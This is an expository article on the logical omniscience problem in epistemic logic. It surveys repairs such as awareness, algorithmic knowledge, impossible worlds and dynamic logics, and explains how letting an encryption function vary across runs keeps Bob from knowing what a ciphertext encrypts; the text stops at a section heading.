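# Logical omniscience in models of knowledge, and how unknown random functions avoid it

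## Why do standard models say that an agent knows every consequence of what it knows?

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief. Philosophers developed its modern form in the 1950s and 1960s, and computer scientists and economists now use it to reason about what the parties to a protocol, bargain or game know about the world and about one another. In most of its models, agents know all valid statements and all logical consequences of what they know, including consequences that no person or machine could work out. Logicians call this idealization logical omniscience. Real agents are not logically omniscient. For example, a student can know the axioms of arithmetic without knowing whether a given hundred-digit number is prime.

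This idealization causes a practical difficulty in cryptography. *An Epistemic Foundation for Authentication Logics* (Halpern, van der Meyden and Pucella, 2017) gives an example. Alice encrypts a message m with a key k and sends the resulting string to Bob, who does not have k. Intuitively, Bob does not know that the string is m encrypted with k, since he has no way of telling what it encrypts. But once the encryption scheme is fixed, and provided that no two encryptions produce the same string, it is a mathematical fact that this string is m encrypted with k. In the standard models every agent knows every such fact, so Bob knows what the string encrypts even without the key.

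### Worlds, runs and points

Standard models define knowledge using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. An agent knows a statement if it is true in every world that the agent cannot rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates this with Zoe, who can hear a yard but cannot see it. The hen clucks whenever it is in the yard, and the dog never barks. When Zoe hears clucking, two worlds remain possible, one with only the hen and one with both the hen and the dog. Both worlds contain the hen, so she knows it is there, but only one contains the dog, so she does not know whether it is there.

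Computer scientists who study communicating systems give the word "world" a more concrete meaning, and Halpern and colleagues follow their usage. At every moment, each agent has a local state containing all its information, such as the keys it started with, the messages it has sent and received, and possibly a clock reading. An environment state contains whatever else matters. The environment state and the local states of the n agents form a global state (sₑ, s₁, …, sₙ). A run is a function that assigns a global state to each time 0, 1, 2, …, so it describes one complete possible history. A point (r, t) is a run r together with a time t. A system is a set of runs, and an interpreted system adds a rule that determines which basic statements are true at each point.

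Two points are indistinguishable to an agent if the agent has the same local state at both. The knowledge operator K then has a short definition:

Kφ is true at (r, t) if and only if φ is true at every point that the agent cannot distinguish from (r, t).

A system with three runs can illustrate this. Alice encrypts either "attack" or "retreat" with the key k, and the cipher turns "attack" into 0110 and "retreat" into 1011. Bob has a clock but no key, and he receives the string at time 1. In one of the runs, an eavesdropper copies the string on its way to him.

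| Run | Alice encrypts | Bob receives | Eavesdropper copies the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | attack | 0110 | no |
| r₂ | retreat | 1011 | no |
| r₃ | attack | 0110 | yes |

At time 0 Bob's local state is the same in all three runs, since his clock reads 0 and nothing has arrived. Alice chooses "attack" in two of the runs and "retreat" in the other, so Bob does not know which she chooses. At time 1 in run r₁ he holds the string 0110. He has the same local state at only one other point, (r₃, 1). The eavesdropper copies the string in r₃ but not in r₁, so Bob does not know whether anyone has copied it. These conclusions are sensible. But Alice encrypts "attack" at both of these points, so under the definition Bob knows that she did, even though he does not have the key.

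Adding runs with thousands of other keys and messages does not help if encryptions are unique, because no other message and key produce the string 0110. As long as Alice sends only encrypted messages, she has encrypted "attack" with k at every point at which Bob holds 0110, so Bob knows both the message and the key. Halpern and Pucella (2012), in *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, note that most concrete encryption schemes allow collisions, in which different messages and keys produce the same string. Collisions would leave Bob with some uncertainty, but unlike someone who cannot compute, he would still know the full list of message and key pairs that produce his string.

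### How omniscience follows from the definition

Logical omniscience comes from two properties of K, and each takes only a few steps to prove.

One is closure under known implication. Suppose that at some point Bob knows φ and also knows that φ implies ψ. Take any point that he cannot distinguish from this one. By the definition of K, φ is true there, and so is the implication from φ to ψ. Every point obeys the ordinary laws of logic, so ψ is true there too. Since this holds for any such point, ψ is true at all of them, and Bob knows ψ. In symbols:

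(Kφ ∧ K(φ → ψ)) → Kψ

The other property is necessitation, also known as knowledge generalization. If φ is true at every point of the system, then it is true at every point that Bob cannot distinguish from his own. So Bob knows φ, whatever his local state contains.

Together, the two properties imply that Bob knows every logical consequence of what he knows. If φ logically implies ψ, the implication is true at every point, so Bob knows it by necessitation. If he also knows φ, then he knows ψ by closure under known implication. This holds however long the proof of ψ from φ is.

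The derivation also doesn't depend on what local states are like. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it holds in any Kripke model, which is a set of worlds with a relation that specifies, for each world, which worlds the agent considers possible there. Adjusting that relation therefore cannot remove omniscience.

Necessitation also applies to statements that are not truths of logic or mathematics, because a statement only has to be true at every point of a system to be valid in it. In the three-run system, it is valid that Alice uses the key k, because she uses it in every run. Bob therefore knows this at time 0, before he has received anything. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) consider the extreme case of processors that cannot tell any point from any other, and so have no information about where they are. Every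 fact that is true at all points is still common knowledge among them, meaning that all of them know it, all know that all know it, and so on without end.

The encryption puzzle is a case of necessitation. Bob knows that 0110 is "attack" encrypted with k because the modeler treats the cipher as a fixed mathematical function. The cipher has the same values in every run, so Bob considers no run possible in which the statement is false. Propositional logic alone would not force him to know the statement, because it is not a tautology.

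Logical omniscience is a family of properties, and objections to it do not apply equally to all of them. Jago (2006) lists seven in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*. Four are the strong ones already described: knowledge of all valid sentences, and closure under entailment, valid implication and known implication. The other three are milder. Closure under logical equivalence means that an agent who knows a statement also knows every statement logically equivalent to it, however long or obscure. This follows from the definition of K, because equivalent statements are true at exactly the same points. Closure under conjunction means that an agent who knows "φ and ψ" knows φ and knows ψ. Closure under disjunction means that an agent who knows φ knows "φ or ψ" for any ψ.

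Jago ranks closure under entailment as the strongest of the seven. This ranking holds only if entailment covers what follows from several known statements taken together. An agent that drew every consequence of each statement it knew, but never combined two statements, could know φ and know that φ implies ψ without knowing ψ. The differences matter for judging a model because few people would object to closure under conjunction, at least for short sentences, but hardly anyone accepts closure under entailment as a description of human beings.

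The same problem affects the logic of ignorance. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) formulates a version in which an agent who is not ignorant of a statement is not ignorant of any of its consequences. It follows that anyone ignorant of a remote theorem is also ignorant of the axioms that imply it.

### S5 and introspection

Having the same local state is an equivalence relation. Every point has the same local state as itself; if one point matches a second, the second matches the first; and two points that both match a third match each other. These facts give K some further properties, and Halpern and Moses show that it satisfies the logic known as S5. Besides closure under known implication and necessitation, S5 contains three axioms:

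- the knowledge axiom, Kφ → φ: whatever an agent knows is true;
- positive introspection, Kφ → KKφ: an agent that knows something knows that it knows it;
- negative introspection, ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ: an agent that does not know something knows that it does not know it.

In the three-run system, Bob's local state at time 1 is the same in r₁ and r₃. He does not know at either point whether an eavesdropper copied the string. These are the only points he considers possible, so he knows that he does not know.

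The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes negative introspection as quite controversial and reports that the philosopher Timothy Williamson argues against positive introspection for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observations. These disputes are separate from the one about omniscience. For example, *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) sets out a logic in which explicit knowledge avoids logical omniscience but largely keeps the introspective properties of S5.

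### Hintikka's problem and his first reply

The possible-worlds analysis of knowledge goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka and his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Hintikka saw the difficulty from the start. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls it inadmissible to infer that someone knows q merely because they know p and q follows from p, "for the person in question may fail to see that p entails q".

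Hintikka's first response was to keep the rules and reinterpret what they describe. Suppose that p entails q and that someone knows p but denies knowing q. Hintikka called this combination "indefensible" rather than "inconsistent", because in ordinary speech "inconsistent" suggests irrationality or dishonesty. There is an argument from p to q that the person would accept, and after hearing it they could not reasonably keep denying that they know q. On this reading, the logic describes what a person would be committed to after following the argument to its end.

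Jago argues persuasively that this reply fails. Some sentences are too long for anyone to parse, so some entailments have no argument that a given person would accept. Some logicians also reject classical rules of inference that a proof may need. Conversely, almost everyone accepts without argument that nothing can be red all over and green all over at once, yet Hintikka's logic does not count this as something every agent knows. Hintikka could avoid these cases by requiring only that a proof of q from p exists, whether or not the person would accept it. But then "indefensible" means only that q follows from p, and the account gives no reason to think that the rules describe knowledge.

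Another reply is that deduction adds no information, so anyone who knows the premises of a valid argument already knows its conclusion. Jago answers that it is hard to maintain that mathematicians learned nothing when Fermat's Last Theorem was first proved. Hintikka came to take the objection more seriously. In *Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated*, included in his selected papers (Hintikka 1989), he calls the assumption of logical omniscience obviously mistaken and treats it as a grave objection to the whole approach.

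### Knowledge that a designer ascribes

Computer scientists found a better defense, although it covers only some applications. *What Can Machines Know?*, by Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), describes knowledge in these models as external. A system's designer ascribes knowledge to a component based on the information in the component's state. The component does not compute this knowledge and cannot answer questions from it. *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, even ascribes knowledge to wires. In this sense, "Bob knows φ" means that Bob's local state and the set of possible runs together guarantee that φ is true, whether or not Bob could ever find this out.

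This notion works well for designing distributed protocols, the rules by which separate computers coordinate through messages. In an example from Halpern and Moses, a designer may reason that once the sender of a packet receives an acknowledgement, it knows the packet has arrived and can safely discard its copy. The sender doesn't need to reason about anything. The designer only has to check that the packet has arrived in every run in which the sender has that acknowledgement.

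The definition is most useful for proving that a task is impossible. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals on opposite hills will win if they attack together, and either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. If general A proposes an attack at dawn, A cannot rely on it until B's acknowledgement arrives, B cannot rely on it until A acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on. Halpern and Moses prove that an attack would require common knowledge of the attack, that the generals can never attain it by messenger, and that under any correct protocol neither ever attacks. Unlimited reasoning power would not help the generals, because they lack information about whether a messenger got through, which no calculation can supply.

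The example also indicates why the defense has limits. For plain facts about a system, assuming omniscience can credit agents with too much knowledge but never too little. If an agent's information does not settle a fact, no computation on that information will settle it, so a finding of ignorance is reliable. Halpern and Moses use this when they prove lower bounds. They let each processor's knowledge depend on its complete history, because a processor that cannot perform an action with that much knowledge generally cannot perform it at all. A finding that an agent knows something is less informative, because the agent may have no practical way to extract the fact from its information.

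In cryptography, this weakness makes the definition unusable. The security of an encrypted message usually depends on the difficulty of a computation, and information the adversary already holds fully determines the message. Halpern and Pucella examine the Needham–Schroeder–Lowe protocol, in which two parties confirm each other's identity by exchanging encrypted nonces, values that each party creates for that exchange. The protocol is secure only if the nonces stay secret, and a natural way to express this is to say that the adversary does not know that it has seen them. Under the standard definition, that statement is false whenever the adversary intercepts an encrypted message containing a nonce, even without the key. The definition therefore cannot distinguish a secure protocol from one that sends its secrets unencrypted.

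Similar problems arise wherever calculation is hard. Halpern and Pucella give three cases in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. To perform optimally, a distributed protocol may need knowledge that no fast algorithm can compute. An adversary may be unable to factor a large number. The players of a game may be unable to compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In each case, a model of ideal reasoners predicts behavior that the real agents cannot produce. The textbook chapter fully accepts that an agent that has to act on its knowledge must be able to compute it, and that external knowledge is not enough for such agents.

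Bob is an agent of this kind because he has to decide what to do with the string 0110. To describe him correctly, a model must either change the definition of knowledge or keep it and include runs in which the string encrypts something else.

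## Which repairs change the definition of knowledge, and what does each cost?

Logical omniscience follows from defining knowledge as truth in every world that an agent cannot rule out, so many logicians have proposed other definitions. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella describe four popular proposals in a common notation. A model has a set W of possible worlds and a set W′ of worlds that the agent considers possible. Under the standard definition, the agent knows φ (written Kφ) if φ is true at every world in W′. Each proposal adds a component to the model and changes this definition.

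| Approach | Added component | Kφ is true at world w if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | a set C(w) of formulas for each world | φ is in C(w) |
| Awareness | a set A(w) of formulas for each world | φ is true at every world in W′, and φ is in A(w) |
| Algorithmic knowledge | an algorithm that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" | the algorithm answers "Yes" to φ |
| Impossible worlds | worlds in W′ but outside W, each with a set C(w) of the formulas true there | φ is true at every world in W′, including the impossible ones |

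One test case is the number N = 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1, which is prime and has more than seven million digits. Alice understands what a prime number is and has wondered whether N is one, but she has not done the calculation. Under the standard definition, she still knows that N is prime, because it is prime in every possible world.

### Four ways for Alice not to know

In the syntactic approach, Alice does not know that N is prime because the modeler has left that formula off her list. This describes her ignorance accurately but does not explain it. The modeler has to decide which formulas she knows before building the model, so we cannot learn anything new about her knowledge from the model. Kurt Konolige's 1986 version explains more, because it generates the list from a few starting formulas by fixed rules of inference. The agent does not know any formula that the rules cannot derive.

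Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced awareness in 1988 to capture the idea that people cannot know anything about a concept they have never thought of. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. King William III knew that England could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. He could therefore consider the sentence "England can avoid war with France", but not the logically equivalent "England can avoid war with France, and it either can or cannot avoid nuclear war with France".

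Alice's ignorance is different, because she has the concept of a prime and has asked herself whether N is one. The modeler must still leave "N is prime" out of A(w) to stop her from knowing the answer, so "aware" has to mean something closer to "has worked out". Halpern and Pucella also point out that a single world, in which N is prime, is enough to describe her. Oddly, she then doesn't know that N is prime but never considers it possible that N is composite.

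Awareness logic can also count someone as knowing an answer they could not have derived, as *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* illustrates with a geometry exam. Two students see the same diagram and must say whether angle x is 30 degrees. The proof uses the theorem that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two remote interior angles. Only one student has this theorem in mind, so the other misses an intermediate step. But the answer follows from facts that both students have learned, so it is true at every world that either considers possible. The exam question also makes both aware of the statement "x is 30 degrees". By Fagin and Halpern's clause, both students therefore know the answer, including the one who missed the step.

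The paper's repair lets awareness affect which worlds an agent can tell apart. An agent cannot distinguish two worlds that differ only in statements it is unaware of. The weaker student cannot distinguish the actual world from a second world in which the intermediate step is false, or that second world from a third in which x is not 30 degrees. Under the new definition, an agent knows a statement only if it is true in every world reachable through a chain of such indistinguishable pairs, so this student does not know the answer.

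The repair doesn't help with Alice. An agent who is aware of every basic statement in a tautology still knows the tautology. If "N is prime" is a basic statement that is true at every world, Alice knows it as soon as she thinks of it. The paper explicitly sets aside ignorance that comes from limited computation, such as a chess player's failure to find a checkmate.

*Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) makes computation part of the definition. It divides an agent's local state into data and an algorithm. The agent knows φ if the algorithm outputs "Yes" when given φ and the data. "No" means that the agent does not know φ, and "?" means that it cannot compute whether it does. The algorithm belongs in the local state because the existence of a correct procedure is not enough. For any statement, either "always answer Yes" or "always answer No" gives the right result, but this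 doesn't help an agent who cannot tell which to follow. The division also separates knowing how from knowing that. An expert and a novice at blackjack can have the same information but compute different things from it.

Suppose Alice's algorithm divides N by every whole number from two to a million. It finds no divisor and returns "?", so she does not know that N is prime. If the algorithm used a better test and had enough time, it would return "Yes", and she would know.

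The definition allows an algorithm to answer "Yes" to a false statement, in which case it describes belief rather than knowledge. Halpern, Moses and Vardi call an algorithm sound if it answers "Yes" only when the agent knows the statement in the standard sense, and "No" only when the agent does not. An algorithm that always answers "?" is trivially sound. An algorithm is complete if it never answers "?". If an algorithm is both sound and complete, algorithmic knowledge coincides with standard knowledge, and the agent is logically omniscient again. The main drawback of this approach is that the modeler must specify an algorithm, so "Alice knows that N is prime" becomes a claim about the output of one particular test.

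Hintikka proposed impossible worlds in 1975, and Veikko Rantala developed a semantics for them in 1982. At an impossible world w, the set C(w) alone determines what is true, so a statement and its negation can both be true there, or neither. Suppose Alice considers two worlds, one where N is prime and one where it is composite. The second is impossible, but she cannot tell, so she does not know whether N is prime. The modeler can also make "Alice does not know that N is prime" true at both worlds, and then she knows that she does not know this.

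Halpern and Pucella find impossible worlds the most natural way to describe her state of mind, and only this approach, of the four, represents her as uncertain between two alternatives. However, it is hard to decide which impossible worlds to include.

### What the four approaches can represent

For any finite list of formulas, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly the formulas on the list. Halpern and Pucella credit this result to earlier work. In a syntactic model, C(w) is the list. In an algorithmic model, the algorithm returns "Yes" for exactly the formulas on the list. In an awareness model, the awareness set is the list and the agent considers no world possible. W′ is therefore empty and every formula is trivially true throughout it, so the agent knows exactly the formulas in the awareness set. In an impossible-worlds model, W′ contains one impossible world at which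 exactly the listed formulas are true.

The list can contain "N is prime" together with its negation, or a conjunction without either of its parts. Halpern and Pucella prove that a formula is valid in these models only if it is a propositional tautology when each statement of the form Kφ is treated as atomic. No law specific to knowledge is therefore valid, not even Kφ → φ, so an agent can "know" a falsehood. A modeler who wants such a law has to impose it as an extra condition.

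The proof for awareness depends on an agent who considers no world possible, which is implausible. If the agent must include at least one possible world among those it considers possible, the four approaches are no longer equivalent. The syntactic and algorithmic approaches do not change, since their clauses do not use W′. In the impossible-worlds and awareness approaches, everything the agent knows must be true together at some possible world, so the agent cannot know both φ and its negation. With impossible worlds, an agent who knows that it knows φ must also know φ. With awareness this can fail, because the agent may be aware of the statement "I know φ" without being aware of φ. If the agent must consider every world in W possible, including the actual one, this difference disappears, and the only law of knowledge in both approaches is that whatever the agent knows is true.

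### Adding probability

Probability makes the difference more important, because the agent needs at least one world to assign some probability to. Suppose Alice would bet at even odds that N is prime. In an awareness model, N is prime at every world she considers possible, so the statement has probability 1. Halpern and Pucella show that equivalent statements, because they are true at the same worlds, always have equal probabilities, even if the agent has not noticed the equivalence. This is harmless if the probabilities describe objective chances, but it is a serious defect if they are meant to describe Alice's own opinion, since awareness limits what she knows but not what she thinks likely.

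Impossible worlds make the bet easy to model. Alice assigns probability one half to the world in which N is composite. But the approach also allows the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to more or less than 1. Suppose she assigns 0.5 to a world where only "N is prime" is true, 0.3 to a world where only its negation is true, and 0.2 to a world where both are true. The statement then has probability 0.7 and its negation 0.5, which sum to 1.2. If neither is true at the last world, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, which sum to 0.8. In both cases, the probabilities of the worlds sum to 1. Without further restrictions, the only ordinary rule that still applies to a statement's probability is that it lies between 0 and 1. A modeler can restore the usual sum by admitting only worlds where exactly one of the two statements is true.

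Elliott (2019), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, raises another objection. A proposition in these models is a set of worlds, and once impossible worlds are included, most such sets do not correspond to anything a sentence could express. A probabilistic model then assigns Alice degrees of belief in a vast number of propositions that nobody could state. This counts against impossible worlds as a general theory of what people believe, though a small model with two or three worlds is still usable.

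### Choosing an approach

Halpern and Pucella recommend choosing a repair based on why the agent is ignorant. Awareness works well for an agent who has never thought of something. For example, someone planning for a military attack may be unable to imagine one of its outcomes. The modeler then leaves every formula that mentions this outcome out of the awareness set. Standard economic models of unawareness can be understood this way.

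For an agent with too little computing power, the choice of repair depends on how much the modeler knows about the computation. Suppose Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message. If Eve must be using one of a few known algorithms, algorithmic knowledge is the right model. If Alice has no idea how Eve would decrypt the message and cares only whether she has succeeded, an awareness model is simpler. Eve is aware of the message in some worlds and not in others, and Alice assigns a probability to each group of worlds.

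Impossible worlds best suit an agent whose picture of the situation is mistaken or incomplete, as in the case of N. Halpern and Pucella regard these worlds as part of the agent's own view. By contrast, an awareness model always describes the agent from outside, because someone who has never thought of a statement cannot imagine a world in which it is false.

This advice is sensible, but it leaves most of the work to the modeler. In every approach, the added component determines what the agent knows, and the theory does not specify where that component comes from. The algorithmic approach has an advantage here because other people can inspect and run an algorithm.

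### Neither omniscient nor incompetent

Real agents are not omniscient, but they can reason. Someone who knows that it is snowing, and that it is cold whenever it snows, can work out that it is cold. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, sets two requirements for a solution. First, an agent's knowledge should not be closed under any logical law, because repeated use of even a simple rule leads to conclusions that the agent will never reach. Second, an agent who knows the premises of a valid inference and the relevant rule should be able to infer the conclusion if it has enough resources.

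Rasmussen argues that none of three prominent repairs (impossible worlds, awareness sets, and replacing classical logic with a weaker one) meets both requirements. If impossible worlds can be arbitrarily illogical, an agent need not know any consequence of what it knows. If every world obeys some rule, such as the rule that φ and ψ together yield "φ and ψ", the agent knows everything that can be derived from its knowledge by applying that rule any number of times. Awareness sets have the same problem. With a weaker logic, the agent still knows everything that follows in that logic from what it knows.

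Admitting only worlds that respect easy inferences fails as a compromise, because if the premises of a proof are true at such a world, so is the conclusion, however long the proof is. Rasmussen credits the argument for this to Jens Christian Bjerring and Mark Jago. Suppose the premises of a long proof are true at a world but the conclusion is not. Then some line of the proof is the first that is not true at that world. All the earlier lines are true there, and this line follows from them by a single use of a simple rule, so the world violates an easy inference.

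Bjerring (2013), in *Impossible worlds and logical omniscience*, proves that under certain standard conditions, any attempt to model a moderately logical agent with possible and impossible worlds yields an agent who is either logically omniscient or extremely illogical.

This is a strong argument against one family of models, but it does not refute algorithmic knowledge. An agent could use an algorithm that searches for proofs of up to a thousand lines from a set of premises. It would know the easy consequences of the premises but not the remote ones. Its knowledge would not be closed under simple inferences, because some statements that take a thousand lines to prove have consequences that take one more. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, though, and a description of what the agent knows at one moment does not include what it could find out with more time.

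### Reasoning as a series of steps

Rasmussen traces the problem to this last gap. Impossible-worlds and awareness models describe what an agent knows at the end of a process of reasoning and omit the process. Rasmussen's logic includes it by adding statements of the form ⟨R⟩^λ φ, which means that φ is true after some application of the rule R at cost λ. The cost is a whole number that stands for the time the agent needs. For modus ponens, the rule that takes an agent from φ and "φ implies ψ" to ψ, the logic yields

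(Kφ ∧ K(φ → ψ)) → ⟨MP⟩^μ Kψ

This differs from closure under known implication only in the operator ⟨MP⟩^μ. An agent who knows the premises does not automatically know ψ, but can learn it at cost μ. Longer arguments combine several operators. An agent who knows "not not φ" and "φ implies ψ" can learn "φ and ψ" by removing the double negation, applying modus ponens and joining the two results. The total cost is the sum of the three steps' costs. Alice could learn that N is prime in the same way, but only through a very long series of steps.

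The logic makes the strong assumptions that the agent never forgets anything and that the facts stay the same while it thinks. The modeler must also supply the rules and their costs. Rasmussen inferred from the form of the axioms that knowledge is not closed under the rules, and left a semantics for later work. Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, gave a semantics in which each reasoning step is a transition between worlds, and proved a corresponding logic sound and complete. Solaki also developed a version with impossible worlds and extended it to account for the resources that reasoning uses.

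Some older logics also model steps of reasoning. In the step logics of Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis, an agent can carry out one step of reasoning at each moment. Halpern, Moses and Vardi treat these as a special case of algorithmic knowledge, in which the local state contains every formula deduced so far and the algorithm only checks whether a formula is among them. Ho Ngoc Duc's logic has an operator that means "after some course of reasoning", and an agent can eventually come to know every tautology of classical logic. This captures competence well, but the operator applies whether the reasoning takes a second or a thousand years, so the logic cannot distinguish an easy theorem from a hopelessly difficult one.

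*A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Skipper, 2019) applies the idea to impossible worlds. Its models represent what agents can infer as well as what they already believe. Mai (2024) developed another dynamic logic with impossible worlds and compared it with Bjerring and Skipper's.

These logics avoid Bjerring's dilemma because an agent can be competent without its knowledge being closed under any inference rule. The worlds can be illogical while the agent's ability to draw conclusions remains orderly. These logics improve on models that omit reasoning, but their predictions are only as good as the rules they use and the resources they assume each inference takes.

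### The cost of proofs and the cost of evidence

Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets proposed a test of whether an entire system is logically omniscient in *Logical Omniscience via Proof Complexity* (2006). A system is not logically omniscient if, whenever "F is known" is valid in it, F has a proof whose size is at most a fixed polynomial function of the length of "F is known".

Standard epistemic logics fail this test if, as is widely believed, the complexity class PSPACE is larger than NP. If F is valid, then so is KF, which is one symbol longer. To pass, a system would therefore need a short proof of every valid formula. A computer that could guess proofs could then confirm validity quickly, which would put the problem of checking validity in NP. But checking validity in S5 with several agents is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, so it is outside NP if PSPACE is larger.

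Justification logics do better by making evidence explicit. The statement t:F means that t is evidence for F, and t records how that evidence supports F. When F has only very long proofs, t is long too, so the size of the proof stays in proportion to the length of t:F. Artemov and Kuznets show that these systems pass the test for statements with explicit evidence but still fail it for the plain operator K. Their test is useful because it turns a vague complaint about unrealistic agents into a precise question about proofs. But it does not determine what any particular agent can compute, and a polynomial bound can still allow proofs far too long for a person.

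*Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) considers the resources needed to obtain evidence instead of those needed for inference. In its logic, F_a φ means that evidence for φ is available for the resource a, which may be an amount of time, money or battery power, or a security clearance. For example, a robot exploring a network uses battery power on each path, and two pieces of evidence together require the sum of what each requires separately.

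Deduction, however, takes no additional resources in this logic. If φ implies ψ is a theorem, any resource that gives evidence for φ also gives evidence for ψ. Majer and colleagues remark that even tautologies may take substantial resources to establish, as hard mathematical proofs do, and their basic logic does not assume that tautologies can be established without resources. But because all tautologies imply one another, they must all require the same resources, so a theorem with a book-length proof requires no more than "p or not p". The logic therefore describes agents who need resources to make observations, and it does not address Alice's difficulty with N.

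### Worlds that violate arithmetic but obey logic

Halpern and Pucella also sketch a way to choose impossible worlds. People usually describe the possibilities they have in mind by a condition instead of listing them, and some worlds that meet the condition may be impossible. For example, suppose one rule permits female students to play sports and another forbids female faculty members to play. A person who applies both rules without checking whether they conflict will include a world in which a woman is both a student and a faculty member. That world is impossible because she is both permitted and not permitted to play.

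For primality, the construction starts from the k numbers that Alice cares about and includes one world for every way of labeling each one prime or not prime, which gives 2ᵏ worlds. A test then removes the worlds she can recognize as impossible. At first it removes none. If she works out that one number is prime and another is composite, it removes the three quarters of the worlds that disagree with her results.

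Only one of the 2ᵏ worlds labels every number correctly, so the others are arithmetically impossible. But none of them contains a logical contradiction, and Halpern and Pucella's formal definition counts every consistent world as possible. Their model is therefore an ordinary possible-worlds model with the standard clause for K, though they do not say so. Alice knows every propositional consequence of what she knows, so she is still too good a logician by Rasmussen's standard, but she does not know which of the numbers are prime until she calculates.

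## How can a model keep the definition of knowledge and still withhold hard facts?

In the standard models, Bob knows that 0110 is "attack" encrypted with k because the cipher has the same values in every run. In their 2017 models, Halpern, van der Meyden and Pucella keep the definition of knowledge but let the encryption function have different values in different runs. Bob can then consider two runs possible in which the same string encrypts different messages, so he does not know which message it encrypts.

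Suppose Alice replaced each message with a string from a private codebook that she had drawn up that morning. Bob has not seen the codebook, so for all he knows it pairs 0110 with "retreat", and the standard possible-worlds definition of knowledge describes his ignorance correctly. The construction treats a cipher as if it were a new codebook in each run. Bob's inability to compute something then becomes a lack of information, which the definition handles well.

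*Modelling Cryptographic Keys in Dynamic Epistemic Logic with DEMO* (van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, 2012) describes a dilemma that makes this approach attractive. A logic that ignores computational limits makes cryptographic protocols trivial, because it erases the difference between easy and infeasible calculations, but a logic of limited reasoners has trouble with very obvious inferences. The paper's solution is to assign encryption and decryption to additional, virtual agents instead of the agents who exchange messages. The difficulty of reversing a cipher then becomes a restriction on who can communicate what to the virtual agents, so unlimited reasoning power no longer makes the protocols trivial. Halpern and colleagues also restrict what agents can observe instead of how well they reason, but without adding agents.

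The 2017 construction also uses a simpler logic than *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, because it needs only the standard knowledge operator K. In that paper, Halpern and Pucella use standard knowledge to represent what the participants believe can happen in the protocol, and algorithmic knowledge to represent the adversary's computational limits, such as an inability to factor.

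### Strings and message terms

For the cipher to vary, the model needs a way to refer to an encrypted message without specifying its symbols. Halpern and colleagues therefore distinguish strings from message terms. A string is the sequence of symbols that an agent sends or receives, such as 0110. A message term describes how a message is built. The simplest terms are plaintexts, keys, nonces and agents' names. Larger terms are built by pairing two terms, written (m₁, m₂), or by encrypting a term with a key, written {m}ₖ. Formulas of the logic are also terms, so a message can contain a statement about what somebody knows.

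A postal worker can know that a letter is addressed to Canberra without knowing that it is addressed to the capital of Australia. In the same way, Bob can know that he has received 0110 without knowing that he has received {attack}ₖ.

Agents in the model send and receive only strings. The formula recv_B(0110) means that Bob has received the string 0110, and the formula [{attack}ₖ] = 0110 means that 0110 represents the term {attack}ₖ. To say that Bob has received "attack" encrypted with k, the modeler combines the two, using a variable x that ranges over strings:

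∃x (recv_B(x) ∧ [{attack}ₖ] = x)

In words, Bob has received a string that represents {attack}ₖ. He directly observes that he received the string, but he may not know that it represents {attack}ₖ, which is a fact about the cipher.

Real protocols often require agents to handle strings they cannot interpret. Leuștean and Macovei (2021), in *DELP*, describe the Needham–Schroeder protocol, in which Alice asks a server for a key to share with Bob. The server's reply contains the new key and a packet for Bob that is encrypted with a key only he and the server have. Alice forwards this packet without being able to read it. She knows exactly which string she is forwarding, but she cannot confirm what term it represents. The modeler needs strings in the language to state both facts, because with terms alone, any description of the packet would also describe its contents.

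### What each run determines

In each run, the environment's initial state determines which string represents each term. The encoding is therefore not part of any agent's local state, so no agent has automatic access to it. It also stays the same for the whole run, so anything Bob learns about it remains true. For example, if 0110 represents {attack}ₖ at time 1, it still does at time 50.

If the encoding could vary without limit, all communication would be unintelligible. In some runs the plaintext "attack" might be encoded as the string "retreat", and Bob could not understand even an unencrypted message. Halpern and colleagues therefore require the encoding to satisfy some constraints in every run. Every agent knows whatever is true at all points, so every agent knows these constraints.

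Keys, names and plaintexts represent themselves. If Alice sends the word "attack" unencrypted, Bob receives the string "attack" and knows the message. This constraint preserves the difference between a secure protocol and one that sends its secrets unencrypted, a difference that standard models with a fixed cipher lose.

Pairing works the same way in every run, because joining or separating two messages requires no secret. Suppose Bob receives a string that joins the name "Alice" to 0110. He knows that the message has two parts and that the first is Alice's name, but he doesn't know what the second part encrypts.

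Encryption is unique, meaning that within a run, no string is the encryption of two different messages, or of the same message under two different keys. Without this constraint, a ciphertext might have no definite meaning even for someone with the right key. Because of the constraint, Bob also knows that 0110 cannot represent both {attack}ₖ and {retreat}ₖ. If he knows that Alice sends only encrypted messages and she sends him 0110 twice, he knows that she sent the same message both times, whatever it was. This is correct for a cipher that always turns the same message into the same string. Alice can hide the repetition by including a fresh nonce each time, because the terms {(attack, n)}ₖ and {(attack, n′)}ₖ are different and so have different strings.

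Within these limits, the encryption function can vary freely. Similar messages need not have similar encryptions, and an encryption under one key reveals almost nothing about encryptions under another, except that they are different strings.

### Two runs that swap the ciphertexts

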